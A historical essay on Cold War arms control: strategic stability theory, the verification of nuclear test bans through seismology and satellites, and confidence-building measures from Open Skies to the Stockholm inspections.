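Suppose each side has 100 missiles. With one warhead per missile, the attacker uses up its whole force and still faces 20 missiles, so neither side has a reason to go first. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker ends up with 80 missiles against 4. In a crisis, each side would know that the other could do this and would be tempted to fire before it lost its own missiles. A treaty that counted only missiles would treat the two cases as the same.

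The key measure is how many enemy missiles the attacker destroys for each one it fires, which is 0.8 in the stable case and 4.8 in the unstable one. This calculation leaves out a lot. The victim's four surviving missiles still carry 40 warheads, which could destroy many cities and might be enough to deter a cautious attacker. The victim might also launch on warning, which would save its missiles but make a false alarm far more dangerous. If half of the victim's missiles were on submarines that the attacker could not find, those 50 would survive in either case, plus a few on land.

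Schelling used a similar sum to show that a higher limit can be safer than a lower one. Suppose that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target:

- If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker has to destroy half of them, which takes about 200 missiles.
- If it has 400, the attacker has to destroy three-quarters, which takes about 800.
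- If it has 800, the attacker has to destroy seven-eighths, which takes about 2,400.

In Schelling's calculation, if both sides agreed on 200 missiles, either could attack with what it already had, but if they agreed on 800, a cheat would have to build and hide another 1,600. Wohlstetter likewise argued that if strategic weapons were abolished, nearly any concealed weapons would give a decisive advantage, so inspectors would have an almost impossible job. Schelling admitted that his calculation was too simplified to be a strong argument for arms races, but it does show that anyone proposing a cut has to work out what the remaining forces could do to each other.

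### The synthesis of 1960 and 1961

The people working on these questions met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1960. By then the Eisenhower administration had held talks on ending nuclear tests and on preventing surprise attack, without reaching an agreement. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), the summer's work led to an issue of *Daedalus* that autumn, a larger collection edited by Donald Brennan, *Arms Control, Disarmament, and National Security*, and Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control*. Halperin, then very junior, had badgered Schelling into writing a short primer on the whole subject. In London, Hedley Bull published *The Control of the Arms Race* in 1961, in which he similarly doubted that fewer weapons would mean more security.

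The new approach started from the fact that even enemies share some interests. Neither superpower wanted an accidental war, and both would be safer if neither could gain by striking first. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, his essay from the 1960 *Daedalus* issue, argued that these shared interests did not depend on trust, and that negotiators might do better to admit that they distrusted each other. The kind of forces an agreement left each side with mattered more than the number.

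Schelling found submarines reassuring because they could wait out an attack. He even thought it might be better for Americans if Soviet submarines were also hard to find, because Soviet leaders would then have less reason to fear a first strike. The US Navy had to keep looking for ways to detect submarines, but the country could reasonably hope that none existed.

An accurate missile that can hit missile silos gives its owner a reason to strike first, but an inaccurate one that can hit only cities does not. A policy of stability therefore favours weapons that threaten civilians and tries to restrain those that threaten other weapons, which leaves each side holding the other's population hostage. Schelling called this arrangement "a poor second best" to a peaceful, disarmed world, but did not think that total disarmament would necessarily last. An arms race could start in a nearly disarmed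 world too, and the first country to rebuild might gain far more from a small lead than it would in an armed one.

He also expected much arms control to happen without treaties. In 1960 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were not testing nuclear weapons, although they had signed no agreement, because each expected the others to resume if it did. Simple limits suited this kind of restraint best, because two rivals can both recognise "no tests" but are unlikely to arrive independently at the same complicated list of permitted tests.

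Schelling acknowledged that experts would disagree about whether a given weapon was stabilising, and that the answer could change before diplomats had finished negotiating. A reconnaissance satellite, for example, might give a defender warning one year and help an attacker find targets the next. He was also unsure whether the Soviets would be interested at all.

### Washington and Moscow in the 1960s

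Some of these ideas came from people with close ties to government. The Harvard Crimson reports that Harvard's Center for International Affairs, where Schelling worked, held seminars on arms control and security policy that included Walt Rostow and Carl Kaysen, both of whom served in the Kennedy White House. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, also brought in people from RAND.

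McNamara adopted the theory in stages. Kennedy's government sped up the Polaris submarines and put new land-based missiles in hardened silos, in line with the case for a second-strike force. But in a speech at Ann Arbor in June 1962, McNamara said that the main aim in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's forces and spare its cities. Weapons capable of destroying those forces would also be useful for a first strike. By the middle of the decade he had moved to "assured destruction", which meant being able to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. That was defined as killing between a fifth and a third of its people, depending on the year, and destroying at least half of its industry. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, he argued that each side's build-up was driving the other's.

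Official policy partly caught up with the main ideas between about 1961 and 1967. Assured destruction was chiefly a way to decide how many weapons to buy, and American war plans still aimed many of them at Soviet forces. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) adds that the government kept promising its allies and the Senate a nuclear advantage. McNamara defended the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests by arguing that it could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at the underground tests the treaty still allowed.

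Soviet doctrine developed differently. Under Stalin, it played down surprise and held that deeper factors, such as popular morale and economic strength, decided wars. After his death, Soviet officers began to write about surprise nuclear attack and the need to forestall one. Nikita Khrushchev declared in 1956 that war with the capitalist countries was no longer inevitable. In January 1960 he said that the Soviet Union could disperse and hide its missiles well enough to retaliate after any surprise attack, a claim close to Wohlstetter's idea of a force that can strike second.

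Soviet military planners nonetheless prepared to fight a nuclear war and win it. *Military Strategy*, a 1962 textbook edited by Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, called for massive strikes on the enemy's nuclear forces, economy and government at the outset of a war. Soviet leaders generally saw no conflict between trying to prevent a war and preparing to win it. They also did not accept that a country should leave itself open to attack for the sake of stability. When President Johnson and McNamara pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences in June 1967, Kosygin replied that defences did not cause the arms race.

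Moscow eventually agreed to restrict missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. An interim agreement signed with it froze the number of missile launchers on each side but not the number of warheads each missile could carry, so both sides could still move from the stable case in the example towards the unstable one. Cameron reports that by 1985 Schelling thought arms control had "gone off the tracks". Schelling complained that negotiators were still arguing over the number of weapons, while accuracy, speed and the number of warheads for each target went largely unchecked.

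## How did verification become possible?

The missile freeze of 1972 covered launchers partly because each superpower could photograph the other's launchers from orbit. In 1946, the only way to check on another country's atomic work was to send inspectors. Between those years, scientists and diplomats began to work out what a state could learn about a rival from a distance and what still required a visit. Much of that work was about whether a country could test a nuclear bomb undetected.

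### The 1958 Conference of Experts

In 1957 the United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed, as they had in 1946, about whether controls or a ban should come first, but both thought a halt to nuclear testing might be a manageable start. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how President Eisenhower then insisted that scientists agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a treaty. Khrushchev had dismissed such technical talks as a delaying tactic and argued that experts could not solve political problems, but he agreed to the talks in May 1958.

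Scientists from eight countries, four on each side, met in Geneva that July and August to decide whether anyone could reliably detect violations of a test ban. They readily agreed that instruments could pick up tests in the air and the oceans from sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. Underground tests were harder to detect because a deep enough explosion kept its debris in the ground, leaving only seismic waves as evidence, which earthquakes also produce.

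The experts recommended a worldwide network of 170 to 180 control posts. About ten would be on ships and the rest on land, 1,000 to more than 3,500 kilometres apart, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. Each land post would have about ten seismic sensors. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* summarises the experts' findings that the network would identify at least 90 per cent of five-kiloton events and locate them to within about five miles. (A kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of high explosive, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) The network would identify only a small share of one-kiloton events.

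Some earthquakes would still look like five-kiloton tests. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that Soviet experts expected about 20 unexplained events a year and the Americans about 100. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, inspectors would have to visit the site of each event and search forty to eighty square miles.

The experts had seismic data from only one underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier in September 1957, and even those data were in dispute. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected Rainier no more than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 based on a recording made in Alaska. But as Console notes, that recording contained many other signals of similar size within 24 hours.

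### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction. In most earthquakes, two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing the ground in some directions and pulling it in others. The first movement from an explosion should therefore be a push at every station, while an earthquake should produce a push at some stations and a pull at others. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake also tends to produce stronger waves along the surface. In many cases depth rules out an explosion, because nobody can put a bomb thirty kilometres down.

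The 1958 experts relied heavily on the first movement. It is easy to read in a strong signal, but in a weak one background vibration from wind, sea and traffic can hide it. The same vibration can hide surface waves, and depth is hard to judge for a shallow event with few stations nearby. These clues are therefore least useful for small events, which are also the most common. Mines and quarries also produce explosions. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes an automatic system that located more than 12,000 events, most of them mining blasts, in the Nordic region and north-west Russia in 18 months in the early 1990s.

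With better instruments, only smaller events remain ambiguous. Much of the improvement came from arrays, which are groups of seismometers whose recordings a computer combines. A wave reaches each instrument at a slightly different time, so the computer lines up the recordings before adding them together. Adding 25 recordings makes the signal 25 times as large but random noise only about five times as large, because the noise partly cancels out. The ratio of signal to noise therefore improves about fivefold. In December 1988 a Norwegian array of 25 instruments, only a few kilometres across, detected a Soviet test of 0.2 kilotons about 4,000 kilometres away in Kazakhstan.

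### New data and a new way to cheat

Diplomats opened test-ban talks in Geneva on 31 October 1958. That month, the United States finished the Hardtack II test series, in which five underground explosions produced useful seismic data. James Fisk, who had led the American experts at that summer's conference, told officials that the new data were "considerably more reliable" than those from the Rainier test, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The data suggested that small tests were harder to detect and identify than the experts at the conference had thought.

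Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data, but sent their seismologists to discuss them in November 1959. The two delegations fitted different formulas to the same five explosions. For a yield of Y kilotons, the Americans put the seismic magnitude at 3.65 + log Y and the Soviets at 4.2 + ⅔ log Y, which give these values:

| Yield | American formula | Soviet formula |
|---|---|---|
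| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 |
| 22 kilotons | 4.99 | 5.09 |

The formulas nearly agree on large explosions but differ by about half a magnitude unit at one kiloton. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a half-unit difference means about three times as many earthquakes that could hide a test. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton test. The Americans later estimated 25,000, while the Soviets first estimated 7,400 and then 3,000.

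The difference came partly from choices about which data to trust. The Soviet seismologist Yuri Riznichenko left out two Californian stations that had given unusually low readings, as well as every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where he thought readings were unreliable. The American statistician John Tukey replied that other statisticians would look at anyone who did this "in a very peculiar way".

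The Americans also brought a theory called decoupling, which scientists at RAND had developed at the suggestion of Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed a test ban. If a bomb goes off in a large enough underground cavity, the pressure on the walls is lower and the rock carries away a weaker wave. The theory predicted a signal up to 300 times smaller, so a bomb twenty times as powerful as Hiroshima's could escape detection. Soviet scientists replied that a cavity would make no difference, or might even strengthen the signal. Later experiments in Sweden confirmed the basic theory, but also showed that decoupling works less well at high frequencies, which newer instruments could record. Cheating this way would still have required digging an enormous cavity in secret.

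Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was desirable. Hans Bethe was a prominent supporter of a ban, but he defended the decoupling theory alongside one of its originators, who opposed a ban. Barth found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists were arguing in bad faith, or that Washington had told the American scientists to stress disagreement. The data were so limited that scientists could honestly interpret them in the way that suited their government.

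Nobody built the 1958 network, but a comparison with later networks suggests that it could have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3, rather than the magnitude 4 its designers expected. If so, it could have detected an ordinary one-kiloton test even by the American formula, although its operators would still have had to distinguish that test from thousands of earthquakes.

### Three inspections or seven

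Because of the dispute, the US Defense Department increased its spending on seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. By 1970 its test-detection programme had cost about $450 million and had put 125 standard seismic stations in more than 60 countries. In March 1962, however, the US government still saw no reason to change its view that underground tests needed an international control system, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*.

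By early 1963 the argument had narrowed mainly to how many inspections a year each side would have to allow. Khrushchev offered three and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that the two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and that neither number came from a technical expert. Both were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government would accept.

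Whether a given number of inspections was enough depended partly on how many unexplained events were expected each year, and the American and Soviet estimates from 1958 differed widely. Suppose that a country cheats once in a year and that inspectors choose at random among that year's unexplained events. If there are 100 such events, as the Americans had expected, seven inspections give a 7 per cent chance of visiting the right place. If there are 20, as the Soviets had expected, three inspections give a 15 per cent chance. The Soviets could therefore consider three inspections generous while the Americans considered seven too few. Real inspectors would do better than this by visiting the most suspicious sites first, but a government would still have to decide what risk of being caught was enough to deter a cheat.

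The negotiators did not agree on the number. The treaty signed that August contained no verification system. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but not underground tests. Ringdal and colleagues attribute the omission to the lack of a scientific basis for monitoring underground tests. That is partly true, but by 1969 an international group of seismologists had concluded that stations could easily detect tests of ten kilotons or more anywhere in the world, and tests as small as about one kiloton in most regions. The superpowers could have banned at least the large underground tests then. Instead, the United States set off one of nearly five megatons in 1971, and the Soviet Union set off one of four megatons in 1973.

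### Satellites and the 1972 agreements

Satellites had already changed what each side could see. In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from a Corona spy satellite, and later flights photographed Soviet missile sites and airfields. Soviet diplomats called this espionage until about 1963, by which time the Soviet Union was also using spy satellites. After that the two governments tolerated each other's satellites, but no agreement protected them.

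The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the interim agreement on missile launchers provided that protection in 1972. Both relied on "national technical means", meaning a state's own satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors used to check compliance. Each side agreed to use them in line with international law, not to interfere with the other's, and not to impede verification by deliberately concealing its forces. Neither text mentioned satellites, which was useful because the US government did not publicly admit to photographing the Soviet Union from space until 1978.

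This method worked only for things that a camera could count. A missile silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Satellites also could not see how many warheads were inside a missile. In 1970 the United States proposed banning multiple warheads on condition that inspectors could check, and Moscow refused. Verification was only part of the problem, because Washington was ahead in this technology and reluctant to give it up.

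The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), signed in 1979 but never ratified, avoided the problem with a counting rule. If a side had ever tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. Each side could observe the other's test flights from outside its territory, so neither had to look inside the other's missiles.

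### Why inspectors had to wait

Inspectors needed only notebooks and tape measures, so a lack of technology does not explain the long delay. Soviet leaders still objected, as they had in 1946, to foreign inspectors, whom they regarded as spies. In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to allow observers at some large nuclear explosions for civil engineering, but that treaty did not take effect until 1990.

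Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, was willing to accept much more. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these were mobile, so satellites could hardly prove that none remained. Inspectors visited missile bases, watched the missiles being destroyed and kept a permanent watch on the gates of one factory in each country. They monitored the Soviet factory because it still made a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one.

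The United States had asked for even more, including short-notice inspections at almost any site. It dropped the demand when the Soviet Union showed that it might agree, partly because US agencies and contractors did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings.

*The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations* (Alecsandru, 2020) describes two views of how trust relates to verification. The usual American view during the Cold War was that less trust called for more verification. The other is that governments need some trust before they will accept much verification. The INF Treaty fits the second view better, because the Soviet Union accepted inspectors as its relations with Washington were improving. But Gorbachev also wanted to reduce military costs, so trust may not have been the only reason.

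The two countries then let each other measure nuclear tests on site. A 1974 treaty had limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and some Americans thought Soviet tests were well over the limit. In 1988 each country set off an explosion at its own test site while the other's specialists measured it. The yields were similar, but one Norwegian seismic array recorded a magnitude of 5.1 for the Nevada test and 6.9 for the Soviet one. Much of the gap arose because the rock under Nevada absorbs far more of the seismic energy. In 1986 scientists had proposed using a different seismic wave as a better guide to yield. That wave gave a magnitude of about 5.97 for the Soviet test, which was consistent with the limit. Ringdal and colleagues, who worked at the institute that developed this measurement, report that the controversy over yields then ended.

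### The Group of Scientific Experts

While governments argued about inspectors, seismologists from both sides were designing a monitoring system for a complete test ban. After an expert meeting in Geneva in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete and that the work needed a permanent group with a mandate from governments. Sweden proposed one, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts.

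Its job was to specify an international monitoring system. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, says that governments limited it to seismology for political reasons. It had no power to negotiate, and taking part did not commit anyone to a treaty. By March 1978 the group had a basic design:

- more than 50 seismological stations around the world;
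- a system for exchanging their data;
- international centres to process the data and share the results.

The stations would routinely report a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. These reports were short enough to send by telex over the network that weather services used. Full recordings were far larger, so stations would supply them only on request, for events that looked suspicious.

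The group then tried out the system in three worldwide trials, using mostly natural earthquakes:

| | 1984 | 1991 | 1995–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 75 stations in 37 countries | 60 stations in 34 countries | 43 main and 90 auxiliary stations, with 60 countries taking part by the end |
| Data | Basic measurements | Measurements and sections of recordings | Continuous recordings from main stations, others on request |
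| Data centres | 3 | 4 | 1 |

These trials changed the design. In 1991 the four centres each analysed the data and took turns merging the results into one list of events. The group concluded that a real system should have a single centre, so the third trial used one in Arlington, Virginia. It had about 50 staff and cost around $30 million a year, which the United States paid.

The Group of Scientific Experts was never entirely separate from politics. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) credits it with keeping the idea of a test ban alive when there was little or no political appetite for one, and describes its research as unconnected to negotiations. That is true of much of the 1980s, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were discussing a test ban when the group started work, and those talks later collapsed. Soviet caution also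 held the group back for a decade. In July 1986 the Soviet ambassador suggested exchanging full recordings much more widely, and the group could then redesign its system around digital data. Soviet experts also began to attend workshops outside Geneva, which they had not done for many years.

Negotiations on a complete test ban opened in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had stopped testing. Under their mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, negotiators had to take the group's work into account. They chose most of the treaty's 50 primary seismic stations from those in the third trial, and adopted the group's list of 120 auxiliary stations with slight changes. The Arlington centre's software later went to the treaty organisation in Vienna.

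The same talks allow a rough comparison between seismology, which had twenty years of shared work behind it, and techniques that had almost none. Negotiators also wanted to detect radioactive particles and gases, low-frequency sound in the air, and sound in the oceans. Few countries knew much about these methods, so experts had to work out during the talks what the methods could achieve. Negotiators still agreed on 80 radionuclide, 60 infrasound and 11 hydroacoustic stations by 1996, so long preparation was not strictly necessary for agreement. But seismology addressed the hardest problem, underground tests, and Dahlman says the seismic system served as a template for the others. Negotiators left out satellites, which had not been through comparable joint trials and would have been very expensive.

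Much of the published history comes from the group's own members. Dahlman was its chairman from 1983 and Ringdal its secretary throughout, so they may be inclined to stress its influence. But the list of stations and the transfer of the software are solid evidence that the group shaped the treaty's verification system. Its work is the strongest case so far of shared technical work coming before a political agreement. Dahlman thinks the official framework helped because it made governments more willing to pay for stations and tests. Having only two chairmen in twenty years also helped. Daley, writing about how to monitor the computing used to train AI, calls the group an imperfect model because it took two decades and worked within an arms-control system that already existed.

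### How much verification is enough?

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999. In *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force*, Woo and Hoell identify verification as a key concern in the Senate vote, although they regard the treaty's verification provisions as unparalleled in arms control. The treaty has still not taken effect, because some of the 44 states that must ratify it first have not done so.

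The political scientist Nancy Gallagher explains results like this by arguing, in Daley's summary of her history of nuclear verification, that "adequate" verification is a political judgment. Scientists can measure how small a test their instruments can detect and how often the instruments raise a false alarm, but these measurements cannot settle how much remaining risk a country should accept. Opponents of a test ban could assume that a cheat would find perfect rock and dig a huge cavity unnoticed, and then call any remaining chance of cheating unacceptable. Supporters, who also used real technical facts, could point to how difficult this would be and what would happen to a cheat who was caught.

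The numbers of inspections proposed in 1963 support this view, as does the United States' retreat in 1987 from its own inspection demands. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty explicitly leaves member states to decide whether an event was a violation. Its data centre locates events and can filter out those that look natural. Once the treaty is in force, sending inspectors will require at least 30 votes on a council of 51 countries.

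Gallagher accepts that her argument has limits. Technical evidence narrows the range of defensible positions. In 1958 nobody could honestly have promised to identify most one-kiloton underground tests, however much political goodwill there was. Evidence can also settle narrower disputes, such as whether particular Soviet tests exceeded 150 kilotons. Since 2006 the monitoring network has detected all six North Korean tests, which makes it harder to argue that the system does not work. A senator could still ask whether it would detect a much smaller explosion in a well-built cavity, and whether such a test would matter militarily. Seismologists can help answer the first question, but the second depends on what the country fears a rival could gain from the test.

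## Where did confidence-building measures come from?

Confidence-building measures are meant to help a government judge what a rival's forces are doing, for example whether bombers on its radar are on exercise, off course or on their way to attack. Seismometers could help it judge whether a rival had tested a bomb, but not why bombers were approaching. The first two serious attempts at confidence-building measures, in 1955 and 1958, both failed.

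### Open Skies

President Eisenhower made the first attempt at a confidence-building measure on 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva. In his speech, which appears in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other photograph their territory from the air. He admitted that nobody knew how to verify that a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons. His plan had the more modest aim of guarding against a large surprise attack. The idea came from a panel of advisers that had met the month before.

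The Soviet leaders gave their answer at a buffet straight after the session. Bohlen (1955) describes Nikita Khrushchev's reaction as "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*. Khrushchev said the flights would only confirm the scraps of information that each side's intelligence services already had, and would leave all the weapons in place. Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov that he would surely have paid a great many roubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that the same knowledge would reassure both sides in peacetime.

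Each of them had a point, because a photograph that shows an airfield is quiet can also help a bomber crew find it. The exchange would also have been uneven, since anyone could learn a good deal about American bases from maps and newspapers, while secrecy was one of the weaker Soviet side's few advantages.

In May 1955 Moscow had proposed control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to give warning of an attack. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, report that Western leaders thought fixed posts were not enough. That December a resolution printed in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (1955) grouped Eisenhower's Open Skies flights and the Soviet posts under the name "confidence-building measures". The Assembly passed it by 56 votes to 7, but the Soviet bloc voted against it, partly because the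 text ignored its wider disarmament proposals, and the two sides reached no agreement to use such measures.

### The 1958 Surprise Attack Conference

The two alliances tried again in Geneva from 10 November to 18 December 1958. Scientists meeting there that August had agreed on a network for detecting nuclear tests, and the US government hoped to keep this conference technical too. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) prepared for "discussions (not negotiations)". The Western delegates brought studies of how inspectors might watch bombers and missiles for signs that a country was getting them ready.

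The Soviet delegation, which apparently included no scientists, brought a political plan. It wanted 28 control posts in Warsaw Pact territory and 54 in the territory of NATO and its Middle Eastern partners, each with three or four officers from each side. It also insisted that the posts would do little good unless foreign armies in Europe shrank and both parts of Germany stayed free of nuclear weapons. CIA's *Probable Soviet Positions at a Technical Conference* (1958) had given Washington some warning in September, forecasting that the Soviet approach would reflect Moscow's general position on disarmament.

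The delegates never settled on an agenda. On the last day the chief Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, accused the West of turning the talks into "a means of preparing a surprise attack", according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Conference at Geneva*. He objected that Western control posts on Soviet soil would gather military information, although the Soviet plan would also have put six posts there.

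The two sides also expected different wars. Clemens and Griffiths explain that Soviet strategists thought large armies would have to follow up a surprise nuclear attack. Armies move by road and rail, so observation posts at junctions would give some warning. The Americans were more worried about bombers and missiles, which observers at those posts would not see. Seismologists did not need to agree on military strategy to work out how small an explosion a station would detect, but nobody could say which forces to watch for a surprise attack without first deciding what one would look like.

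Some Americans also came to doubt the technical approach. George Kistiakowsky, a scientist advising Eisenhower, pointed out that inspectors could not monitor missile submarines. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III* reports that the Western side concluded that any future talks would also have to cover disarmament.

The conference had more influence on strategists than on governments. Wohlstetter had advised the American delegation. In 1960 Schelling credited the attention to surprise attack with much of the recent change in thinking about arms control. He thought even military officers might come to support these measures, because they left each side its retaliatory force. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, he was still citing the conference half a century later when explaining how he came to the idea of stability.

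### The hotline and the accidents agreement

On 16 July 1962 Moscow endorsed several measures adapted from American proposals, including rapid communications between heads of government. The idea of a hotline therefore predated the Cuban missile crisis, which came three months later and showed how badly the two governments needed one. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took about half a day to reach President Kennedy. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled handing his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle.

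The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link on 20 June 1963. It used teleprinters instead of telephones, so each side had time to translate a message and think before replying. They first relied on it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were on their way to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. Soviet ships in the area could watch the aircraft, so Kosygin could check what Johnson had told him.

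The accidents agreement of 30 September 1971 came out of the talks on limiting strategic weapons rather than a single crisis. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. Each side promised to guard against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Each also promised to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and about unidentified objects picked up by its warning systems if they could create a risk of war. Both agreed to give notice of missile tests that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction. A separate agreement signed the same day added satellite links to the hotline.

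### Incidents at Sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft regularly shadowed and buzzed each other, and sometimes collided. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After two rounds of talks, Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1972.

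The agreement does not limit how many ships either navy has, where they sail or whom they follow. It sets rules for how they behave when they meet:

- ships take steps to avoid collisions and stay out of the other side's formations;
- they avoid manoeuvres where sea traffic is heavy;
- ships watching the other side keep a safe distance;
- crews signal what they are about to do, and do not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks.

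When one navy thinks the other has broken a rule, it complains through naval attachés rather than foreign ministries. Officers from both navies also meet every year to review incidents. A collision or near miss can therefore stay a professional matter between sailors.

Pedrozo (2012) reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement taking effect. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were improving in those years anyway, so the agreement may not explain the whole drop. Stronger evidence that it worked is that it kept working after relations soured. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, but the two navies still held their annual review in 1980. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) recounts that a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, persuaded American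 officials to take their complaints to the meeting, since that was its purpose. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the more extravagant social events.

The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, and Soviet ships tried to interfere with American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the channel the agreement provided. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, described the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said that the Soviets stopped. *Trust Began With a Lie* (Naval Historical Foundation, 2016) relies for this account on the memories of American admirals, who may have been inclined to credit the agreement. Still, the Soviet navy had little other reason to comply that autumn.

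The rules are much less useful when a captain means to cause an incident. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that were asserting a right of passage through Soviet-claimed waters off Crimea, and neither side had misread the other. In April 2016 two Russian jets made low, close passes over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, as the U.S. Naval Institute reports, although the agreement was still in force.

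### From Helsinki to Stockholm

On land, the worry was that an army could use an exercise as cover for an invasion. In 1975 the United States, Canada and nearly every state in Europe signed the Helsinki Final Act, which asked them to announce large exercises. They tightened the rules in Stockholm in 1986:

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
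| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | The host may invite them | The host must invite them at 17,000 troops |
| Inspections | None | On request, up to three a year in each country, with no right to refuse |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 km deep along the border | Everything west of the Urals |

In eleven years, the size threshold for announcing an exercise fell by about half, the notice period doubled, and observation became mandatory. Neither document was a legally binding treaty, so a measure can become much stricter without changing its legal form.

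Problems with the Helsinki rules had shown why stricter ones might help. In September 1981, during the crisis over the Solidarity trade union in Poland, the Soviet Union announced a very large exercise, Zapad-81, but did not say how many troops were taking part. The rules also applied only to troops in the field, so they did not cover Able Archer, the November 1983 command exercise in which NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. That exercise alarmed some Soviet officials.

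At Stockholm, a year before the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union also agreed for the first time to inspections of its military activities on its own soil, with no right of refusal. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987.

The next month the two superpowers agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Warner, by then a senator, had promoted the idea with fellow senator Sam Nunn. They had hoped the centres would help manage crises, but the final agreement left that to the hotline. Staff at the centres exchange routine notices, such as warnings of missile launches and the data that arms treaties require. In 2013 the two governments added notices about cyber incidents.

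### What these measures can do without trust

Schelling observed that ancient despots who hated each other drank wine from the same glass. Neither had to trust the other, because a host who poisoned the wine would have to drink it too. Giving notice of military exercises also works without trust, because it makes unannounced troop movements more suspicious.

Suppose that a country's army makes 51 large movements in a year, of which 50 are exercises and one is preparation for an attack. If the country announces none of them, a neighbour looking at any one movement has a 1 in 51 chance of seeing the attack preparation. If it announces 48 of the exercises, only three movements are unexplained, and the chance for each is 1 in 3. The neighbour doesn't have to trust the announcements, as long as its own satellites or observers can check them. An attacker could still announce its preparations as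 an exercise, which is why the Stockholm inspections mattered. The rules also make an exercise more alarming if a country fails to announce it by mistake.

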